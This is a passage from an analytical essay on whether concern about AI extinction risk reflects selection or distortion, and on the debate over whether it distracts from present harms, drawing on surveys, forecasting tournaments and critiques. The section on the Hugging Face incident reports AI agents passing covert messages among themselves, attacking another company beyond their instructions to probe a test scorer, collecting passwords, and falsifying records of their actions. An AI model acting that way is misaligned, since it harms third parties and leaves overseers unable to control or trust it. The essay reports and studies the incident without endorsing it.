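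This is sensible advice, although nobody seems to have tested whether the essays help. The advice changes how people pursue the goal but doesn't make the goal any smaller. Someone who still thinks humanity's survival depends partly on her working hours may start to feel guilty about feeling guilty.

A long-standing LessWrong member who writes as Valentine offered a more radical diagnosis in *Here's the exit*, posted on the site on 21 November 2022. He compared terror about AI to an addiction. He argued that some people carry an old emotional pain unrelated to AI, and that thoughts about the end of the world distract them from it, much as drink distracts an alcoholic. In his view, the fear keeps the body ready for an emergency that will not arrive in the next few minutes, which he took as a sign that the person is not seeing reality accurately. He urged these readers to "get sober" by facing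 the original pain. In the discussion that followed, he said there was basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dealt with this pattern or could at least notice it and stop it from steering them.

The post started a long argument, with 180 comments listed on GreaterWrong (2022), a site that mirrors the forum. One reader recognised his former self in it and thought the advice would have improved both his well-being and his work, though he still believed that AI might kill everyone. Several others said they had reached the same conclusion about AI without having such feelings. Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often bad, but objected to the choice between illness and cure. He argued that people who did important work in the past were mostly still learning to manage their emotions, and that a person can get lost in therapy as easily as in worry.

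Other readers found the post manipulative because it treated disagreement as a symptom, so nobody could dispute the diagnosis without seeming to confirm it. One critic noted that the same text would work against any cause people care about. These objections are right about the post's general claims, since Valentine offered no way to distinguish between someone hiding from an old pain and someone frightened because the evidence is frightening. But the post has some value as a question readers might ask themselves, and even some of its harshest critics thought so.

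Fear of AI can also follow an event. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments convincing in 2022 but not feeling that the danger was real until after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. This is one person's story, but it doesn't fit the idea that the fear must come from something other than events.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine later proposed a more practical check, which was to set a date when people frightened of AI could stop and reconsider. He recalled his parents' stories of earlier alarms, including a warning that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s. Setting a date in advance is a good idea if people also write down what they expect to see by then. Otherwise a calm 2028 could reassure someone who expects disaster in 2035, and a sceptic could remain unmoved by an alarming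 one.

It is unclear how common this distress is. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of guilt, fear or exhaustion among people who work on AI safety, and those who write about their feelings on forums are unlikely to be typical. A useful survey would have to compare AI safety workers with people in other demanding jobs, since many doctoral students and start-up employees are also anxious and tired. It would also have to include people who have left the field, since those who suffered most may be among them.

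## Does the wish bias estimates of the danger?

People can only save the world if it is in danger, so critics suspect that those who want to save it overestimate the risk from AI. They also suspect that such people are more likely than others to join AI safety and to stay in it.

Selection occurs when people who are already worried join the field. Distortion occurs when joining makes them more worried than the evidence justifies, perhaps because their friends, salary and sense of purpose now depend on the danger. Either would make AI safety workers more worried than other people, so their greater worry doesn't show which one caused it. They may also be more worried because of what they have learned, since studying a real danger closely may give people good reason to fear it more.

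Departures can raise a field's average without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that five people put the risk at 30 per cent and five put it at 10, for an average of 20. If three of the less worried leave for other jobs, the average becomes

(5 × 30% + 2 × 10%) ÷ 7 ≈ 24%.

People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to join the field, so its average estimate is a poor guide for outsiders who take it for the judgment of neutral experts. This selection doesn't make anyone's estimate wrong. Most doctors who work on malaria thought it was serious before they started, and they were right. The wish to save the world also doesn't require a high estimate of the danger, since Yudkowsky already had the wish when he was trying to hasten superintelligence.

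### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting short-term events. They worked through four stages, and the institute encouraged them to predict accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's predictions.

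Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates did not converge, although the organisers had hoped they would. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Selection may explain part of the gap, since about 42 per cent of all the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

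The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the median concerned participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent.

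The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. One of the best was a report by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But knowing whether that had happened was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were repeating an old dispute between the outside view and the inside view. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence that this time would be different, while the concerned group thought the sceptics were asking for too much.

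The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picked this out as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The result suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon AI will become dangerous. The study also makes it hard to argue that either side had simply not heard the other's case. It cannot show whose judgement was biased, because people would be equally hard to persuade whether they were attached to a comforting belief or a frightening one.

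### What AI researchers believe

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, so their opinions help show whether the fear is confined to people who want to save the world. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research group with close ties to the rationalist community, ran this round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

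In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more.

A quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania concluded from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies. Hanania is right that there is no expert consensus to defer to, but the survey rules out the idea that only a small movement takes the danger seriously.

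The low response rate is a more serious problem. A commenter on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, made this objection to the previous round, in which 15 per cent replied, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not bother to open such a survey. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the people who ignored the latest one would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share among everyone invited would then be

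(0.10 × 51%) + (0.90 × 20%) ≈ 23%.

That would still be nearly a quarter of the researchers invited, but the median would fall below 10 per cent. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at frontier labs, which publish less than they used to.

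The researchers' forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. People whose answers shift by 56 years with the wording have no firm estimate, so their hopes and fears can more easily influence their answers.

Leaders in AI safety are more worried than these researchers. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, carried out in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk, 59 people gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question was slightly different, but the 15-point difference between the medians is too large for wording alone to explain. Some readers thought essays circulated before the summit might have influenced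 the answers. An organiser replied that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the essays.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI, under a demanding definition, exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. So superforecasters are no longer clearly more sceptical than experts about timing, though these figures don't show how dangerous they think AGI would be. The figures are also predictions of what the panel will say, and the institute had to reword an earlier result after a critic pointed out that it had presented such a prediction as an ordinary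 probability.

### Whether learning the arguments makes people worry

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the ideas behind fears of AI catastrophe for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that they mainly saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

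Field suggested that clearer explanations would help, which assumes that people worry less because they know less. But people who are already worried also read more about the danger, and people who dismiss it have no reason to learn its vocabulary. A survey taken once cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Knowing an argument's name also does not show that the argument is sound.

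In a small study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after Soares gave a short talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and discussed it with Kestin, a physics teacher who also raised objections. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

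The average rose from about 50 per cent before the event to 57 after it, and the change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

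The audience was already very worried when it arrived. Its average was 34 points above that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, while the event added only about 6 points. Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject were roughly as worried as the experts. This suggests that the audience was self-selected, since the title would attract people who already suspected that everyone might die. The comparison with AI researchers is rough, though, because the 2023 survey did not ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded, and AI had advanced since then.

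The study also shows that an hour of argument can make newcomers more afraid. It can't show whether they learned something or were swayed by a persuasive speaker, and Soares, who helped write the paper, has an obvious interest in the first explanation. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with him, even though their answers were anonymous. The ten experts did not become more worried, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before, but two people changing their minds is too few to show a trend. One talk also reveals little about the effect of years spent working among worried colleagues.

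### Late converts and interested optimists

The views of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder to explain by selection, because both spent decades trying to make AI more capable before becoming publicly alarmed in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Bengio has said that he had earlier looked away from the danger, partly because it is uncomfortable to think that one's own work could do harm. In May 2023 both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

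Hinton's and Bengio's warnings carry extra weight because both men had reason to want the danger to be imaginary. But they are well-known examples partly because they changed their minds. LeCun shared the Turing Award with them and knew the same technology, yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as 0 per cent and Hinton's as about 50. Hinton's public figures are often lower, including the 10 per cent within a decade reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. He has explained that he makes some allowance for colleagues who disagree.

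People who build or invest in AI have reasons to underestimate the risk. A researcher who decided that her work could kill everyone might have to abandon her career, and an investor would have to give up a large profit. People who fear AI are also less likely to spend years learning to build it. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason for AI researchers' lower estimates.

The heads of the labs don't fit this pattern neatly. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned chances of about 10 to 25 per cent, at or above the researchers' median. Their financial interest in reassuring people has not kept their estimates low. But labs may also have commercial motives for warning people, and all three men were worried about AI before they founded their companies.

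The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the labs, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admitted that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams were over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside the labs think the danger is high, but not of how many do.

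Some people with no career in AI also worry about its dangers. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which most of the national security experts questioned thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, supported the survey, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

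### Where sceptics underestimated AI

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, but some of the nearer forecasts from the 2022 tournament have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the scores AI models later achieved on three tests:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
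|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. AI researchers have also underestimated it. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 the date had moved to 2042. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

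These results weaken one reason for thinking the worried group had exaggerated, since its members were less wrong about the speed of AI. But those members could still be wrong about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which covered subjects from AI to nuclear war.

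### What the Hugging Face incident tested

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested ideas about how AI agents behave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting failure in July did not understand its significance.

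OpenAI then ran a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on tasks like these kept trying and looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of these tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

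METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that attacking another company was probably outside their instructions, then carried on. Others experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

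The Hugging Face attack supports several predictions that worried people had made. Nobody told the agents to carry it out, and they did not need to hate anyone to do so. They collected passwords and control of computers because these were useful for another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra had worked on AI risk for years, so her surprise is some evidence against the idea that people in the field always expect the worst.

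The incident does not show that AI is likely to cause extinction. OpenAI had reduced these agents' safeguards and asked them to hack, and they were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. To kill everyone, an AI would have to do much more than break into a company, and it would have to keep going when people tried to stop it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask, among other questions, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

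The investigation was also limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable, and let the company remove non-public information. They said the removals had not affected their conclusions, except where their report stated otherwise.

How far the incident should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. It should worry someone who thought AI would never take dangerous steps unless told to. A sceptic who already regarded AI agents as powerful and badly contained software has less reason to change their mind about extinction. Two months later Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was already among the more worried experts,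 so his warning is not evidence of how the incident affected people who were less worried.

### How to tell selection from distortion

Researchers could separate selection from distortion by following people into the field. They would ask for estimates of the danger before anyone applied for a job, since applicants have a reason to sound worried, and repeat the questions every year, including to people who left. They would also need a comparison group, because events in a year like 2026 might raise everyone's estimates. Training programmes with more good applicants than places could provide this group by using a lottery to decide which of them to admit.

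Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants begin with an average estimate of 20 per cent while other AI researchers give 10. Three years later, the applicants who won places give 27 per cent, those who lost the lottery give 23, and other researchers give 13. Everyone's estimate would have risen by 3 points, probably because of events, and joining would have added another 4 points to the winners' estimates. Of the final 14-point gap between the winners and other researchers, 10 points would have existed before anyone joined and 4 would have come from joining.

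The 4 points might reflect learning or distortion. To find out which, researchers could ask both groups of applicants to make predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as whether an AI agent will evade a particular kind of safeguard. If the people who joined predicted such events more accurately, they probably learned something. If they kept predicting alarming events that never happened, their fear is probably distorted. Either result would be only indirect evidence about extinction, because the two groups in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on near-term questions, yet their estimates of the probability that AI would end humanity differed eightfold.

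## What the wish leads people to discuss, and whether present harms lose attention

Even if people who fear AI have judged the danger correctly, they could do harm by talking about extinction so much that others neglect the damage AI does now. Police have arrested innocent people after a face recognition program picked out the wrong face. Hiring software trained on the CVs of past employees can reject applicants who don't resemble them. Cegłowski complained in 2016 that fear of superintelligence distracted programmers from the ways people use AI to exploit one another. Judging this charge first requires knowing how a private wish to save the world becomes a subject that students, funders and politicians discuss.

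### How a wish becomes a research question

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, takes its name from the number of hours in a typical working life. It advises readers to choose a problem before they choose a job, and it compares problems by how much good one more worker would do:

The good done per extra worker is the product of three ratios: the good done per percent of the problem solved, the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in workers, and the percent increase in workers per extra worker.

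The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra worker. 80,000 Hours calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. For anyone who counts future lives, discrimination and job losses score far below extinction on scale. They can also score lower on neglectedness. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the organisation's early message was, in summary, that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential safety.

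A problem becomes less neglected as people take the advice to work on it. In 2022 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, so one more would have added 0.25 per cent to the workforce. In a field of 10,000, one more would add only 0.01 per cent and, other things being equal, do a twenty-fifth as much good. Ahmed argued that AI safety was no longer neglected and that its advocates should now explain what they meant to do with their power. But in March 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought might arrive within a few years. By its own formula, this makes sense only if the danger had become more pressing faster than the field had become crowded.

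In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, published *So You Want to Save the World*, a LessWrong essay for people who had chosen the problem and wanted to know what to do about it. He told most readers to donate, and gave those able to do research a list of open problems. Some were technical, such as how a machine could rewrite its own code without changing its goals, or how to give it goals that reflect what people value. Others were strategic, such as how to prevent an arms race. These questions follow sensibly from the belief that one superintelligence will decide the future, but someone who had started from wages or policing would have written a different list. Muehlhauser later joined Open Philanthropy, the large funder of effective altruism, where he helped fund work on similar questions through grants for AI policy.

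Researchers then restated the questions in terms that engineers could use without sharing the original fear. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect the engineering problem of "negative side effects" with Bostrom's machine that makes paper clips. They also connect "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI whose work people can't fully check, with controlling a superintelligence. An engineer can work on either problem for years while thinking only about the product she is building.

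### What Ahmed and her colleagues observed

Ahmed began studying this community with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes through his Future Fund. They published their results in *First Monday* as *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), which examines four activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

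They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job training language models at a technology company, where she reads papers from the forums in her spare time. At some point she realises that the community that has guided her career is also shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

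Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its research and recruitment support each other. For example, a forecast gives newcomers a reason to join, and some of them write the next papers and forecasts. Members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach many places where people make decisions about AI.

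Ahmed also reported from her interviews that members posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly, partly because they thought the matter was urgent. Some people wore clothes with effective altruist slogans while telling her that they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. Many seemed to want a place where they could discuss the danger without being laughed at. Although Ahmed is a critic, most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest. Some people who took money from the Future Fund were not members. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that the fund had paid for computer science professors to skip a term's teaching, and that the professors regarded it as an ordinary grant.

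The community's vocabulary spreads along with its money and advice. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts for their "inside view" on which research would reduce existential risk the most, what its "theory of change" was, and whether it could backfire. Prizes can have a similar effect even when they invite disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who greatly raised or lowered its estimate of the danger from AI. A sceptic could have won, but only by arguing about the probability of catastrophe.

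The study describes well how the community recruits and persuades, but it doesn't measure how far the ideas spread. Ahmed and her colleagues chose the four activities themselves and deliberately left out other communities. Scholars of AI ethics have their own conferences, foundations and favourite books, and without a comparison nobody can tell whether AI safety is unusually close-knit or merely well organised. The fieldwork also began when Bankman-Fried's money was at its peak, a few months before his company collapsed.

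The paper appeared in a special issue for critical work about power in AI, much of which had struggled to find a publisher. According to Hendrix's interview with the issue's editors, contributors reviewed one another's papers in a process one editor called "supportive." People who disagreed with the premise therefore had fewer chances to object before publication, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

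Ahmed's claims about influence are the hardest to assess. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms. A fifth is a large share for a small field, though most people on the lists came from elsewhere. Paying journalists' salaries could affect what a newspaper covers. Comparing these journalists' articles with those of their colleagues on the same desk could show whether it does.

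### The charge in the words of its holders

Timnit Gebru, who later helped to develop the TESCREAL critique, complained in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that effective altruism was setting the research agenda and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She partly blames fear of AGI for the harm, because some of the people who feared it founded labs. Roytburg and Miller call the more common version of the complaint the "distraction argument": concern about unlikely disasters uses up talent, money and attention that could help people whom AI is hurting now, many of them from marginalised groups, and so delays justice for them.

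The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a version of the charge to the people who build AI in a keynote speech on 2 December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences. Nearly 10,000 people attended the speech, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). In her abstract (NeurIPS, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*), she criticises both optimists and pessimists for treating AGI as the decisive moment. She thinks "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" could cause chaos long before AGI arrives, or even if it never does.

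Tufekci argues that societies use difficulty as proof. A careful letter of application used to show that the applicant wanted the job enough to spend an evening on it, and a video used to show that something had happened, because faking one was hard. Existing AI makes it easy to write the letter and fake the video, so it can destroy these signals without being cleverer than people, and nobody has replacements ready. She compared the likely upheaval to the religious wars that followed the printing press, which she said had killed proportionally more people than all major wars and pandemics since combined. That could at most be true of the worst-hit regions, such as parts of Germany, because the Second World War killed a larger share of the world's population than the Thirty Years' War did. Her argument about lost proof is strong enough without the comparison, which also fits oddly with her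 view that her colleagues dwell too much on mass death.

An audience member objected that researchers already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction. Tufekci replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction," according to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. Critics usually include job losses among the harms they call neglected, so she was objecting to the size of the events people discuss as well as to how far off they are.

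Landymore also cites Alex Reisner, who covered the conference for *The Atlantic* and noticed that Bengio worried about powerful people using AI to sway public opinion in the future, but didn't mention the fake videos already doing so. Reisner added that many developers were thinking about tangible problems while imagined ones dominated public conversation. If he is right, a famous scientist's speech is poor evidence of what most researchers work on. Some speakers weigh present harms together with possible future ones. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, did so two months earlier in a keynote at a conference on language models, published as Carlini (2025), *Are large language models worth it?*

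People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. In a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast about the wider politics of AI, Qureshi asks whether such politics could distract from the biggest risks, and reports that the safety community is split. The podcast's guest saw a real danger of wasted effort but thought that broad politics and precise policymaking could coexist.

Talk of extinction can crowd out present harms only if the two compete for something limited, such as public concern, researchers' time, money, or lawmakers' attention. Researchers have tested the effect on public concern by experiment and have measured some features of published research. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on total funding or legislation, and it can't be inferred from results about public concern.

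### What headlines do to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described immediate problems such as bias, or described its benefits, and then asked them about the risks of AI.

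Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. They were already much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, which agrees with the polling that placed existential risk last among people's fears about AI.

These experiments are the best available evidence on the charge, and they count clearly against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But they tested how readers respond to headlines, not how editors select them, and an editor with one front page or a conference organiser with one keynote slot still has to choose between topics. They also measured the effect of reading a few headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Tufekci's complaint was about what researchers and public figures discuss, so the results neither support nor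 refute it.

### Whether the two kinds of researcher work apart

Roytburg and Miller looked for a division between safety and ethics research in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, and classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. The similar totals suggest that safety has not crowded ethics out of these conferences. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and the count excludes preprints, where much safety research appears, so the totals do not measure how much effort goes into each subject overall.

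Their headline result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations take place within one camp. They describe this as more than four in every five, but the figure seems to cover far fewer people than that suggests. They also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2. For every collaboration across the divide there would then be

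0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety, and

0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics,

so the share within one camp would be

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%.

The figures match only if collaborations with mixed authors, who have published on both sides or at least used both vocabularies, don't count. The division is real among the specialists, since only about half of their collaborations would stay within one camp if they chose partners at random. But the result leaves out the mixed authors, who were 2,328 of the 4,564 with at least two papers, or 51 per cent.

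Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the camps are fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58 per cent of them. That figure fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but it also did so in the randomised networks they built for comparison, so the drop is not evidence that links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile. A more convincing result shows that the camps are somewhat separated, though not cut off from each other. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs across the divide, compared with 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

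Co-authorship shows who works with whom, but two groups could work entirely apart without either taking anything from the other. Testing for crowding out would require following individual students and researchers to see whether those who took up AI safety would otherwise have studied discrimination or surveillance. Ahmed's imaginary student might have, since she began with a general interest in ethics, but a philosopher who stopped working on global poverty to work on AI would not have.

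The word "safety" also covers much more than fear of extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by searching for terms such as "safe", "robust" and "align" together with terms for AI. Many covered practical work on existing systems. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a program misread a blurred image. Others dealt with deliberate attacks or with machines that take dangerous actions while learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with preventing extinction drives away engineers who do this work but don't share the fear.

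The review shows that AI safety research is not all about the distant future, but it is weaker as an answer to the distraction argument. The search ended in November 2023 and left out forums and most preprints, where people who fear extinction do much of their writing. A search for "robust" will also find many papers by engineers who have never heard of effective altruism. None of the eight kinds of risk in the review is discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers, although some of the papers discuss accountability and trust. Present-day safety research is mostly about machines that fail at their task, while the critics often worry about machines that do exactly what a company or police force wants. Silva's finding that safety papers hardly ever mention race is consistent with this difference.

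The disagreement is partly about what "AI safety" should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the simple definition, any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field think and talk about AI safety. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software is safety research.

### Where the money goes

Ahmed told UCLA DataX that belief in AGI as the solution to society's problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms, but she gave no figures. A fair comparison would be difficult because most of the money spent on AGI pays for building it, and investors who expect a profit would be unlikely to spend the same money on studying discrimination. Frontier labs also don't publish complete accounts of their safety spending, and a test that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide could count as work on safety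 or on present harms.

Known grants have gone to both sides of the debate. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation set up a programme of about $20 million with Amazon on fairness in AI. In 2023 it set up one of about the same size on safe machine learning, with Open Philanthropy's help. In October 2025 a group of American foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and the public interest, including AI's effects on workers and democracy. These examples show that work on present harms gets some funding, but they don't show that it gets enough.

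The effect on present harms also depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. If a foundation moves $10 million from malaria nets to AI safety, fewer people are protected from malaria, but research on biased software loses no money. If a university has one post in AI and gives it to someone who studies loss of control over AI because a donor will pay half the salary, a scholar of discrimination may well have lost a job. The distraction argument is more plausible for universities and newsrooms, which have a limited number of places to fill, than for donors who never intended to pay for AI ethics.

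### Whether lawmakers can attend to both

Politicians' time is limited too. Ahmed argued on the Overthink podcast that fear of AI-designed biological weapons had taken energy away from more practical rules, and mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how much attention that was taking up.

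Whether present harms lose attention is a good question, but Biden's order of October 2023 is a poor example of the problem. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and it also told government departments to act against discrimination by software that screens tenants and job applicants. In 2025 California passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has sections on bias, jobs, privacy and copyright, although Roytburg and Miller, who cite it, say that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias.

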